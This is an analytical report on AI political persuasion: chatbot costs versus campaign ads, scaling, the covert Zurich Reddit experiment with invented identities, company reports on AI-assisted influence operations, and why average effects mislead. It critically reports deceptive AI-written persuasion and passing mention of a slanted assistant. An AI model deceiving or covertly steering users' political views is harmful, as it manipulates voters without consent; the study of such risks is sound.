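The same team also tested how many people would talk to a chatbot if an advertisement invited them to. In February 2025 they spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and produced 650 clicks, but only 55 people, about 0.4% of the accounts reached, typed anything to the chatbot. If the conversation moved each of those people by 10 points, the average shift across everyone who saw the advertisements would be about 0.04 points.

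### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with videos of human advocates in two experiments with 10,417 people, to find out whether chatbots would improve on what campaigns already do. The first experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a teacher's three-minute video, which had about the same effect as the chatbot. Since few campaigns can get three minutes of a voter's time, the second used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds and a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows how much each raised support for its position, compared with an unrelated video.

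| Position | Chatbot (pp) | Advertisement (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower college tuition for undocumented immigrants | 20.3 | 19.1 |
| Transgender people's choice of restroom | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| No increase in the federal minimum wage | 12.5 | 9.7 |

Across the three issues, the difference was 0.1 points in favour of the advertisements, with a standard error of 1 point. On the full five-point scale, the advertisements had a small but statistically significant lead. Chatbots were therefore about as persuasive as advertisements among people who received the message, although the advertisements took a minute or less.

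That result is now out of date. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reports an experiment from August 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. On the tuition question, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 points on average and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, but the researchers adapted the video figure from Chen and colleagues' earlier result because a technical fault had replaced the video with a blank page.

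The chatbots' lead over the videos opened mainly because the estimates for the videos fell between the two experiments, perhaps because the samples differed. The chatbots' effect on the tuition question was 20.3 points in both experiments, and their effect on the minimum wage question rose by only about a point. The paper attributes the lead to better models, but the newer experiment is weak evidence that chatbots had become much more persuasive since the spring. It is good evidence that they can be more persuasive than a campaign video.

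### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues then estimated the cost of persuading one voter, counting the cost of getting people to receive the message. For advertising, the calculation has three steps:

1. About 5 points of the video's effect on support for the tuition policy remained after five weeks.
2. People pay less attention outside a survey, so the researchers assumed that a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip would have 1% of that effect, or 0.05 points. One extra supporter therefore requires 1 / 0.0005 = 2,000 views.
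3. Campaign practitioners put the price at $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents each. The cost per persuaded voter is 0.05 / 0.0005 = $100.

For the chatbot, the researchers assumed that the full 5-point effect would last, so persuading one voter would take 20 conversations. They tried three ways to recruit people.

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, the paid research website | $2.39 | $48 |
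| Meta advertisement that offered $1 to take part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Meta advertisement without payment | $3.68 | $74 |

For Prolific, the calculation is 2.39 / 0.05 ≈ $48. The paper has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, with a range of $48 to $75 according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

A "persuaded voter" here is someone who supports the tuition policy five weeks later but wouldn't have otherwise. The experiment didn't measure whether that person would vote differently.

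The weakest input is the assumption that an advertisement keeps only 1% of its effect outside the survey. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners to estimate this figure. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, because earlier field studies had found very small effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. They made no such reduction for the chatbot, even though participants recruited through Meta engaged less with it than those from Prolific. Hedrih adds that participants may have seen the AI as more neutral because they used it in a scientific study.

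The price of advertising is also doubtful. Google's own figures put it between $2.70 and $8.10 per thousand views, far below the practitioners' $50. Changing these inputs one or two at a time gives very different results:

| Assumption | Advertisement | Chatbot on Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $100 | $48 |
| Google's highest price for advertising | $16 | $48 |
| Advertisement keeps 14% of its effect | $7 | $48 |
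| Both keep 14% of their effect | $7 | $341 |

The chatbot is cheaper only in the first row. There is some reason to discount it less than an advertisement, since a person who types replies is at least paying attention. But the published comparison is better read as a best case for chatbots than as a likely price, which is roughly how Chen and colleagues present it.

Two other choices matter less. The team counted a conversation once the person had typed one message. Requiring two would have raised the cost of the paid Meta advertisement from $53 to about $73 per persuaded voter. Their detailed results also put the five-week effect on the tuition question closer to 7 points than 5, for both the chatbot and the video. Using 7 would cut the Prolific and YouTube cost estimates by more than a quarter without changing their order.

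### How far each method could grow

A low cost per supporter is of little use if a campaign can reach only a few people. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that reached all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters. YouTube estimated that a month of advertising would reach 42 million people, which would gain 21,000 supporters if the ads raised support by 0.05 percentage points.

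Meta has a much larger audience than Prolific, but few of its users want to chat. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid advertisement, 73 typed at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 supporters. They think this may be an upper bound, because people respond more readily to a university than to other organisations.

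The paper concludes that advertising is much easier to scale, but its own estimates don't show this. YouTube advertising's estimated monthly total is 21,000, compared with 57,000 for the other method, and the gain per person reached is almost the same for both (0.044 and 0.05 points). Using the median expert's 14% would raise YouTube's monthly total to 294,000 and make the conclusion much stronger.

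### From a few voters to half of them

The follow-up to the expert study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 over five to ten months, allows a similar calculation with newer models. Suppose that 2% of an electorate has one such conversation and nobody else is affected:

0.02 × 12.9 ≈ 0.26 percentage points at once

0.02 × 1.9 ≈ 0.04 percentage points months later

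These are average shifts on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement with a policy, so they can't be read as votes. Shifts this small could decide only an extremely close contest. The later figure is also uncertain, since the interval around the 1.9 points implies an average shift of anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.07 points across the electorate.

Even 2% is ambitious. Fewer than 1% of the people who saw the paid Meta advertisement sent two messages, and Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. An operator with much better access to voters could do far more:

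| Share of voters who have one conversation | Average shift at once (pp) | Average shift months later (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 1.29 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 6.45 | 0.95 |

The estimate depends as much on timing as on reach. Conversations held in the last days before a vote would have effects close to those in the first column, while conversations held the previous winter would have the effects in the second.

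Repetition could also raise the figures. Suppose the same 2% talk to the chatbot every month, each conversation has its full effect, and 40% of the effect survives until the next one, roughly as it did in the 19-model study. By the earlier formula for repeated conversations, their opinions just after each chat would level off at 12.9 / 0.6 = 21.5 points above where they started. The average effect across the electorate would be 0.43 points instead of 0.26. Having one conversation each with twice as many people would raise the average slightly more.

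Nobody has shown that later conversations keep their full effect, and repetition can backfire. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly showed 845 people climate messages. People who viewed scientific authority favourably became more likely to support measures against climate change. Those who viewed it unfavourably found the messages increasingly tiring and became less likely to support such measures. Repeating a campaign to both groups could therefore change many opinions while barely changing the average.

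The calculation also assumes that the conversation replaces nothing. If the 2% would otherwise have talked to a human persuader, whose immediate effect was 7.3 points in the same follow-up sample, switching to AI would add only 5.6 points per person, or 0.11 points across the electorate. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to measure this displacement.

### Whether exposure matters more than persuasiveness

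The number of people reached changed these results much more than anything about the chatbot did. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the same is true of digital content in general, because audiences vary in size far more than messages vary in persuasiveness. For example, a post that a million people see has 50 times the total effect of a post that is twice as persuasive but reaches 10,000.

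The chatbot experiments fit this argument. On the tuition question in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks*, the most persuasive of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4, moved support by 22.4 points and the least persuasive, Grok 4, by 18.8. Choosing the best model over the worst would therefore increase a campaign's effect by about a fifth. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Meta, offering people a dollar roughly tripled the share who talked, from 0.4% of the accounts reached by the advertisement without the offer to 1.2% of the people who saw the one with it.

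Persuasiveness still matters to a campaign. Exposure varies enormously, but a campaign can't simply choose to reach a hundred times more people, because it has to pay for each extra thousand. A better model or prompt improves every conversation and may cost almost nothing extra. Campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online political advertising in the 2024 American election cycle, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, so even a 20% improvement in what they get for their money would be valuable. AEI expects cheap chatbots to help smaller campaigns in particular, because conversation used to require a large staff.

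Research on ordinary campaigns gives a further reason to expect small effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, found in 59 randomised experiments that political advertisements had small effects regardless of context, message, sender or receiver. Kalla and Broockman (2018) found minimal persuasive effects in 49 field experiments on campaign contact in general elections. Chen and colleagues cite this second study to defend their 1% assumption.

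It is unclear how far this applies to chatbots. Most voters in a general election already know which party they prefer, whereas many of the chatbot experiments concern policies people have thought less about. An advertisement is also much briefer than a 14-minute conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues point to field experiments in which canvassers durably changed attitudes through long doorstep conversations. The record of advertising is therefore a better guide to how hard it is to get a voter's attention than to what happens once a voter has agreed to talk.

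### Whether people would refuse to talk

The public might also reject AI persuasion itself. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name an issue that mattered to them. Each person then read a description of a campaign that took the opposite side and wanted to contact them. The study randomly varied whether the description said they would talk to a human or an AI chatbot, and whether it said the aim was to inform or to persuade.

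On a seven-point scale, people in both countries rated contact by AI about 0.6 points less acceptable than contact by a human. They also rated the organisation behind the chatbot about half a point lower and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future.

But people were no less willing to take part when the contact was an AI rather than a human. The difference in willingness was 0.02 points in the United States and −0.03 in the United Kingdom, and the intervals rule out a drop of more than about 0.2 points in either country. In the United Kingdom, the more people avoided political conversations, the more this difference shifted in the chatbot's favour. If that holds in practice, chatbots might reach some people whom canvassers don't.

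These results all concern imagined contact. It is easy to say "fairly interested" in a survey, but few people acted on the real invitation in Chen and colleagues' advertisements. The study is better evidence that openly using AI could damage a campaign's reputation than that it would reduce the number of conversations.

Once people are talking, knowing that their partner is a machine seems to make little difference to how much it persuades them. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, one chatbot introduced itself as an AI and another as Nicole, a teacher in El Paso. Their effects on support for the immigration policies were the same to two decimal places on a five-point scale.

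### When the audience is already there

Most of these obstacles don't apply to a company that controls a popular assistant, because it already has an audience. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for six of the largest chatbots in March 2025, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that people sometimes talk to such systems about politics.

A conversation on Prolific cost $2.39, of which about 5 cents paid for running the model and nearly all the rest went on finding and paying the person. A company whose users come on their own would pay only the 5 cents. If 5 points of the effect last, as Chen and colleagues assume, the cost per persuaded voter would fall from $48 to $1.

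A company with that many users could also have a sizeable effect without arguing forcefully. If half of an electorate used its assistant for political questions, a slant that moved each of them by half a point would shift the electorate's average by 0.25 points, almost as much as the immediate 0.26-point shift from 14-minute conversations with 2% of voters. Half a point is far below what most experiments in this field could detect.

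Hackenburg and colleagues therefore suggest that influence may pass to the companies that build persuasive systems. Even if every campaign had equal access to the best model, its maker could still decide which positions the model would argue for. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* raises the related danger that a malicious actor might gain control of an assistant that people already trust for election advice.

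The main uncertainty is how much of this use is political. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts that AI will reinforce people's existing habits more than it changes them, and someone who ignores political news may never ask a chatbot about it. If only 2% of voters asked chatbots about politics, the half-point slant would shift the electorate by 0.01 points. A company that inserted politics into other conversations could reach more of its users, but they would be more likely to notice.

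## Checking against influence seen outside the laboratory

Estimates of how far AI could move an electorate depend on effects measured in the laboratory and on assumptions about who would listen. Evidence from real forums and campaigns can test those assumptions, because people there can ignore a message and aren't paid to read it. But researchers rarely control who sees the message, so they often can't tell whether people would have changed their minds without it. Successful covert influence is also the hardest to study, because nobody can report an operation that went undetected.

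### A secret experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that OpenAI had used for its rating test. They told neither the users nor the moderators. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes the procedure:

1. A model filtered out new posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
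2. Software randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the AI saw only the post. In the personalised condition, it also saw the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. In the third, a version of GPT-4o wrote the reply after fine-tuning on comments that had earned deltas, the forum's award for changing a poster's view.
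3. The AI wrote 16 candidate replies, and a judge model chose one through a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and an account posted it after a random delay of around 15 minutes.

The researchers counted how many comments earned a delta.

| Author of the comment | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
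| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, fine-tuned on successful comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as the forum's human users. The personalised replies also did better than 98% of the forum's "experts", people who had earned at least 30 deltas. They reported that no user suggested an AI had written the comments.

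Random assignment supports only the comparisons between the three kinds of AI reply. If the posts were split evenly, the 1.2-point gap between personalised and generic replies has an interval from about −7 to 10 points, so the experiment can't show whether the personal details helped. The fine-tuned model's replies probably did worse than the generic ones, by 7.8 points, with an interval from about 0.5 to 15.

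The comparison with humans is much weaker. Human commenters chose which posts to answer and may have spent a minute on a reply, whereas each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts. The human rate also depends heavily on which comments count as attempts to persuade. *ARGUS* (2026) describes an older archive of the forum with 11,643 deltas among 1,017,724 comments, or about 1.1%. The Zurich team got 2.7% by counting only direct replies to a post, which is reasonable because the forum's rules require these to challenge the poster's view. The comparison with experts is more impressive than the one with average users, but posts weren't randomly assigned there either. The researchers did check that the AI's quick replies didn't explain its lead.

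A bigger problem is that the team commented on 1,061 posts but analyzed only 478, dropping the rest because they later disappeared from the forum. If posters who found the AI's reply unconvincing were more likely to delete their posts, the published rates are too high. If the 478 posts were split evenly among the three groups, the published rates imply about 70 deltas. If none of the deleted posts would have produced another, the overall AI rate would be 70 / 1,061, or 6.6%. That is still more than twice the human rate, although deletions could have distorted the human rate too.

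### What a delta is worth

A delta can mean less than a full change of mind. *Change My View?* (2026) separates full reversals from modified views and from concessions, in which a poster acknowledges a good point without fully changing their mind. In an example from the Zurich abstract, someone who wanted higher pay for teachers of in-demand subjects gave a delta to a critic for raising "factors that I previously ignored", which could mean any of the three. Deltas can't be converted into percentage points of opinion change, and the researchers didn't ask posters what they thought weeks later.

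ChangeMyView is also a very favourable setting for persuasion. People go there to ask for counterarguments and can be expected to read them, whereas most campaigns struggle to get people's attention. The experiment has one important advantage over laboratory studies, which is that the posters weren't paid and had no researcher to please. But it doesn't show how people would respond to an unsolicited argument from a stranger.

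Some of the posters may have been bots. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*, argue that the researchers may have tested whether language models can persuade other language models, because so much of Reddit's content now comes from AI. However, they don't estimate how many posters were bots, and bots that awarded deltas freely would have raised the success rate of human commenters as well.

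### False identities and an unpublished result

The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). These invented identities affect the evidence as well as the ethics, because an honest commenter can't choose whichever life story suits the argument.

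Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments. Of these, 42.9% included a first-person claim to an identity, 64.7% appealed to personal experience, and three-quarters cited outside sources such as laws or studies. Earlier research on the same forum found that most human counterarguments contained no appeal to authority.

Jaidka and Ahmed studied what the comments contained but not whether they persuaded anyone, and the released archive doesn't show which condition produced each comment. We therefore can't tell whether the lies helped any comments earn deltas. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot that posed as a teacher was no more persuasive than one that said it was an AI. But claiming to have survived abuse, in a discussion of abuse, may be more persuasive than claiming to be a teacher in a discussion of immigration policy.

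The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. They told the forum's users in April 2025 and objected that the researchers had manipulated people without their consent. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments, but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule.

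Swissinfo reports that the university's ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and recommended informing participants as much as possible. A university spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* that the committee's recommendations weren't legally binding. Alpert and Adams add that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without seeking approval, and falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent.

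The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but declined to block publication because it judged the risks minimal and the findings important. The researchers later decided not to publish, leaving only an abstract written while the experiment was still running. The abstract covers 1,061 posts, whereas The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the final number of AI comments at 1,783. Without the full data, outsiders can't check how the team handled deleted posts or calculated the human rate. The published rates therefore suggest that AI can do well in such a forum, but they aren't a reliable measure of how much better it is than people.

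### A large study with a small test inside it

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* says that a 2023 study by Shin and Kim settled, on a large scale, whether laboratory findings hold in the real world. According to the paper, Shin and Kim analysed more than 780,000 consumer complaints and then asked 210 participants to evaluate 20 complaints written by ChatGPT. The AI versions received a favourable outcome 42.9% of the time, compared with 36.4% for the original human texts.

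The impressive number comes from the observational part of the study. The comparison between AI and humans is based on 20 texts and participants' judgements, so it is closer to the rating tests described earlier than to a field experiment. Complaint handlers also read complaints as part of their job, so even a successful trial with them would show little about whether AI can persuade people who have no reason to pay attention.

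### What influence operations produce and whom they reach

Much of the public information about AI in covert campaigns comes from the companies whose models the operators used. These companies rate campaigns on the Brookings Institution's six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means the content stayed on one platform and showed no sign of spreading. Higher categories mean it reached more platforms, real communities or the news media. The scale measures how far content spreads, but not whether it changes anyone's mind.

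The table shows five cases from reports published in 2026. The campaigns about American technology come from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June), and the fake think tank comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August). The other three come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September).

| Operation | Output | Signs of a real audience | Category |
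|---|---|---|---|
| Two China-linked campaigns about American technology and tariffs | Short comments, cartoons and other images | Little or no engagement with most posts | One |
| Fake local news sites, traced to a French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, on about 70 sites | Little engagement with most articles | Two |
| Election-manipulation service aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | No evidence of spread to real communities | Two |
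| Russian promotion of a supposed think tank | Social media posts and replies | Few views for most posts; 10,000 to 20,000 followers for most Telegram channels | Three (lower end) |
| Russian-run news operation in the Central African Republic | Daily news, scripts and posts | Broadcast on local radio and carried by local news outlets | Four |

The number of articles or accounts was a poor guide to how many people an operation reached. Nearly 9,000 articles attracted almost no readers, while the Russian operators in the Central African Republic reached listeners because they used a radio station that already had an audience. Anthropic likewise observes that, across its cases, operations reached the most real people when state media distributed their material. This fits the argument that control of an existing audience matters more than the ability to write.

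View counts can be faked. In the Malaysian case, operators could set how many artificial views each account should receive, and someone asked for a million on the prime minister's behalf. The operators' dashboard recorded millions of views for one official, but Anthropic couldn't verify that figure.

AI mostly made existing kinds of work easier. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes groups that added AI to their existing methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes operators who combined it with ordinary websites and social media accounts. One of them, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement, tried to use ChatGPT to undermine Japan's prime minister. In Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo calls such Chinese operations "large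 scale, resource intensive and sustained". Nimmo is describing the effort that went into them, not their results.

These cases also test something different from most laboratory studies. The operators mainly published articles and short posts, while the largest laboratory effects come from conversations of about ten minutes. A campaign whose posts nobody reads is evidence that attention is hard to get, but it doesn't test whether conversations persuade. In one of the exceptions, someone cloned a real activist's account to hold live conversations with his contacts in Iran, trying to influence particular people rather than a whole public.

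### What the companies can't see

Anthropic can watch operators plan a campaign and write its material. Once the campaign goes live, Anthropic can no longer see it and relies on public research and other companies' data. Anthropic also bans some operators before they can build an audience, so part of the low engagement is due to early detection rather than weak content.

The companies also see only their own users. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models that operators run themselves, and no American developer can monitor those. Operators who hide well may never appear in a threat report, even if they use ChatGPT or Claude, so the reports can't show how often undetected operations succeed. Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases, so the reports probably don't exaggerate how often known operations fail.

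### AI that texts voters

Political campaigns send billions of text messages in each election cycle. Hackenburg and colleagues write that campaigns and covert operations now reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. These conversations are probably the closest real-world equivalent of the laboratory chats.

A company that sells campaigns an AI service for texting voters can easily count replies, but a high reply rate doesn't show that the conversations changed anything. People who answer a campaign's texts are probably more interested in politics than those who don't, and more likely to vote anyway. A proper trial would need a randomly chosen group of voters whom the AI doesn't contact. Turnout is easy to measure in the United States because public records show who voted, though not for whom.

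Such a trial can easily be too small. Suppose that 2% of the people texted have a conversation, and that it raises their turnout by 5 percentage points from about 50%. The average effect on everyone texted is then 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 points. The campaign would need almost 4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

A better design would send everyone the same neutral question and randomise only those who reply. Half would then talk to an AI that urges them to vote, and half to one that discusses something else. The expected difference would be the full 5 points, and detecting it would require only about 1,600 people per group. With a 2% reply rate, the campaign would have to text about 160,000 people to get enough replies. The result would apply only to people willing to reply, but the reply rate would measure how common they are.

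Campaigns could run trials like this during the American midterm elections of November 2026, provided that they keep a random comparison group and publish the results even if they are disappointing.

An election result can't replace a trial for measuring influence. Anthropic reports that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude for news production and amplified fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the September 2025 parliamentary election. The result couldn't show what effect those claims had, whether her allies won or lost, because nobody knows how people would have voted without the claims.

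### Weak in practice or poorly measured

There is little evidence that AI has changed many opinions outside studies. This may be because AI persuasion is weak in practice, or because it is recent and few people have measured it well.

The failed influence operations support the first explanation, but only for reach. They are consistent with the results of Chen and colleagues' advertisements, which drew few people into a conversation. They provide almost no evidence about the effect on someone who does read or reply. The Zurich experiment, despite its faults, suggests a considerable effect on people who have already decided to listen.

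The second explanation is stronger than it may appear, because effects of the size that laboratory results imply would usually go undetected. In the earlier calculation, conversations with 2% of an electorate moved average opinion by 0.26 points on a 0 to 100 scale. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting that shift by polling before and after the campaign would take about 145,000 people in each poll, even if nothing else changed opinion in the meantime. Ordinary polls therefore could not distinguish a chatbot that worked as well as it does in the laboratory from one that had no effect. They do limit how large an unnoticed shift could be, because two polls of about 400 people each would probably reveal a shift of 5 points, though not its cause.

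The field evidence also lags behind the latest models. The Zurich team used systems from 2024, and none of the influence operations in Anthropic's September report used the company's Fable or Mythos models.

The first explanation fits fake accounts and fake news sites better so far. Operators in several countries have produced large amounts of AI-written material, and most of what the companies found attracted few readers. There is too little field evidence about conversations to choose between the two explanations, and the controlled experiments remain the better guide to what happens once a conversation begins.

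## Why an average effect says little about one person

Controlled experiments measure how far a conversation moves people on average, which is what a campaign needs to know about an electorate. But someone worried about one patient or employee can learn very little from the average about how far that person would move. If a chat raises support for a policy by 5 points on average, everyone may have moved by 5 points, or one person in ten may have moved by 50 points and the other nine not at all.

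### Two ratings, one of them unseen

A chat's effect on one person is the difference between two ratings:

individual effect = rating after the persuasive chat − rating the same person would have given after a neutral chat

Each participant has only one of the two chats, so nobody can observe the rating that person would have given after the other. Researchers can still estimate the average effect, because the average of the individual differences equals the difference between the two groups' averages. But the spread of individual effects depends on how people's ratings after one chat would pair up with their ratings after the other, and the data don't include those pairs.

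The table shows four invented people and two versions of what the persuasive chat might do to them.

| Person | After a neutral chat | After a persuasive chat, version A | Effect | After a persuasive chat, version B | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 25 | +5 | 85 | +65 |
| Ben | 40 | 45 | +5 | 25 | −15 |
| Cara | 60 | 65 | +5 | 45 | −15 |
| Dev | 80 | 85 | +5 | 65 | −15 |

In both versions, the persuasive chat produces the ratings 25, 45, 65 and 85, with an average effect of 5 points. Comparing only final ratings wouldn't show whether the chat raised everyone's rating slightly or raised Ana's a lot and lowered everyone else's.

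A participant's first rating helps estimate what their final rating would have been without the persuasive chat, because someone who started at 20 would probably have stayed near 20. But in the night-bus example, final ratings still had a standard deviation of 15 points around the values that first ratings predicted, so a rating that rose 20 points after a persuasive chat might have risen 15 after a chat about cooking.

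### Narrowing the possibilities

Researchers can compare average effects between subgroups. In the 19-model study, the most persuasive conversations had a much larger effect on people who had disagreed at the start than on participants overall, so the effect can't have been the same for everyone. But a subgroup's effect is still an average, just of fewer people, and a search through many subgroups will turn up some differences by chance. Hackenburg and Margetts tested whether the effect of tailored messages varied with six traits in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). They found a significant difference only for age, with people aged 46 or older more persuaded. If none of the six traits mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of finding at least one significant difference would still be about one in four.

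The spread of final ratings is another clue. If a chat moves everyone by the same amount, the spread stays as it was. If it moves one person in ten by 50 points, regardless of where they would otherwise have ended up, a standard deviation of 15 points grows to about 21. A study with 500 people per group would almost certainly detect that. An unchanged spread is therefore mildly reassuring, but it isn't proof, because version B in the table has exactly the same spread as version A. Among people who gave the same first rating, the limits are:

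difference between the groups' standard deviations ≤ standard deviation of individual effects ≤ their sum

With a standard deviation of 15 points in both groups, individual effects could have a standard deviation of anything from 0 to 30.

Yes-or-no outcomes have similar bounds. If 40% of people sign a petition after a neutral chat and 46% sign after a persuasive one, the persuasive chat turned at least 6% of people into signers. It could have won over as many as 46%, if it also put off all of the 40% who would have signed anyway. That extreme is far-fetched, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how people behave. If we assume the chat put nobody off, it won over exactly 6%.

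Repeated trials come closest to measuring an effect on one person. Doctors sometimes alternate a drug and a placebo in a patient with a chronic illness. A person can't unhear an argument, so a persuasion researcher would have to use a new issue each time. With 20 persuasive and 20 neutral chats, and the same 15-point spread, the estimate for one participant would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way. That is precise enough to identify someone who is extremely easy to persuade, but not to distinguish a 5-point effect from a 10-point one. The estimate would also be of how persuadable the person is about policies in general, which may have little to do with whether they would hand over a password. In the policy experiments of their expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues analysed 16,088 conversations with 4,055 persuadees, or about four each, which is far too few to estimate how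 persuadable any one of them is.

### Errors in both directions

A small average can hide strong influence over a few people. If a chatbot moves one user in 100 by 50 points and has no effect on the rest, its average effect is half a point. A study with 500 people per group would be unlikely to detect that, and the standard deviation would rise only from 15 to 15.8. Yet among a million users, the same chatbot would move 10,000 people by 50 points. Screening out vulnerable participants, as Sabour and colleagues did, makes a study more likely to miss this kind of influence.

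A large average effect can also mislead. In the expert study, 48% of people who had opposed a policy before talking to AI supported it afterwards, so any one person could easily be among the 52% who did not. Attackers also choose a target for what that person controls, such as a company's bank account or the decision to shut down an AI system. People in such jobs have more reason to be suspicious than the average volunteer, and may be more suspicious in practice.

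### Needing someone and needing this one

A fraudster usually needs somebody to fall for a scam, while a spy may need one particular official. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, p, the chance of at least one success among n people is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an AI has an independent 2% chance of persuading each person it targets, it has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of persuading at least one of 100 people, but only a 2% chance of persuading a particular person chosen in advance.

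| Chance with each person | 1 target | 10 targets | 100 targets | 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The spy would need a system more than 40 times as successful to match the fraudster's 87% in one attempt. A test result that should worry a bank with millions of customers may therefore be of little use in judging the safety of its chief executive. Some cases fall in between, such as a system that any one of five administrators could grant access to. An attacker with a 2% chance of persuading each administrator would succeed about 10% of the time.

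The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the first target warns the others, or the bank blocks the fraudster's account, extra targets raise the chance of at least one success by less. In the extreme case, where a trick has a 2% chance of working on everybody and otherwise works on nobody, that chance is 2% whether the fraudster tries one target or 100.

A 2% success rate can also describe two very different populations. Everyone might fall for the scam one time in 50, or one person in 50 might always fall for it while the rest never do. The difference doesn't matter to the fraudster who picks 100 strangers at random, but it matters a great deal to the spy, because in the second population the official would be fooled either every time or never.

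Personal information could help an attacker choose whom to approach or what to say. The fraudster can use it for both, but the spy has already chosen the target and can only use it to adapt the message.

### Adverts that match a personality

Personalisation means adapting a message to the person being persuaded. It is called microtargeting when campaigns do it with data about many small groups or individuals. As Hackenburg and Margetts point out, it relies on people responding differently to the same message. But it helps only if the most persuasive message differs from person to person. If some people are easier to persuade than others whatever the message, a persuader gains by finding them but not by rewriting the message for each one.

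The best-known evidence that they do predates chatbots. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports on three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook didn't let advertisers target personality directly, so the researchers used a database that linked people's "Likes" to their personality questionnaire scores. Someone who liked "Stargate", for example, was more likely to be introverted. In the first campaign, they wrote extraverted and introverted adverts for a beauty retailer, and aimed each style at both extraverted and introverted women.

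Women who saw an advert that matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something, which meant a rise from about 10 to 15 purchases per 100,000 women reached. The extra sales may be worth having for a retailer, but the matching advert changed almost nothing for any particular woman. Matching the advert to personality made no difference to how many women clicked.

The second campaign, for a crossword app, had less consistent results. Matching roughly doubled the installation rate among people low in openness to experience (a preference for novelty over convention). People high in openness installed the app about equally often whichever advert they saw. In the third campaign, an advert that suited introverts beat a game company's standard one, but it is hard to tell from a single comparison whether it won because it matched the audience or because it was a better advert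 in general.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected that these designs don't adequately control for other differences between the groups. Facebook's software tends to show an advert to users it predicts will respond. The introverts who saw the introverted advert may therefore have differed from those who saw the extraverted one. In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues accepted that the software could threaten the validity of such studies in general but considered it unlikely to explain their pattern of results.

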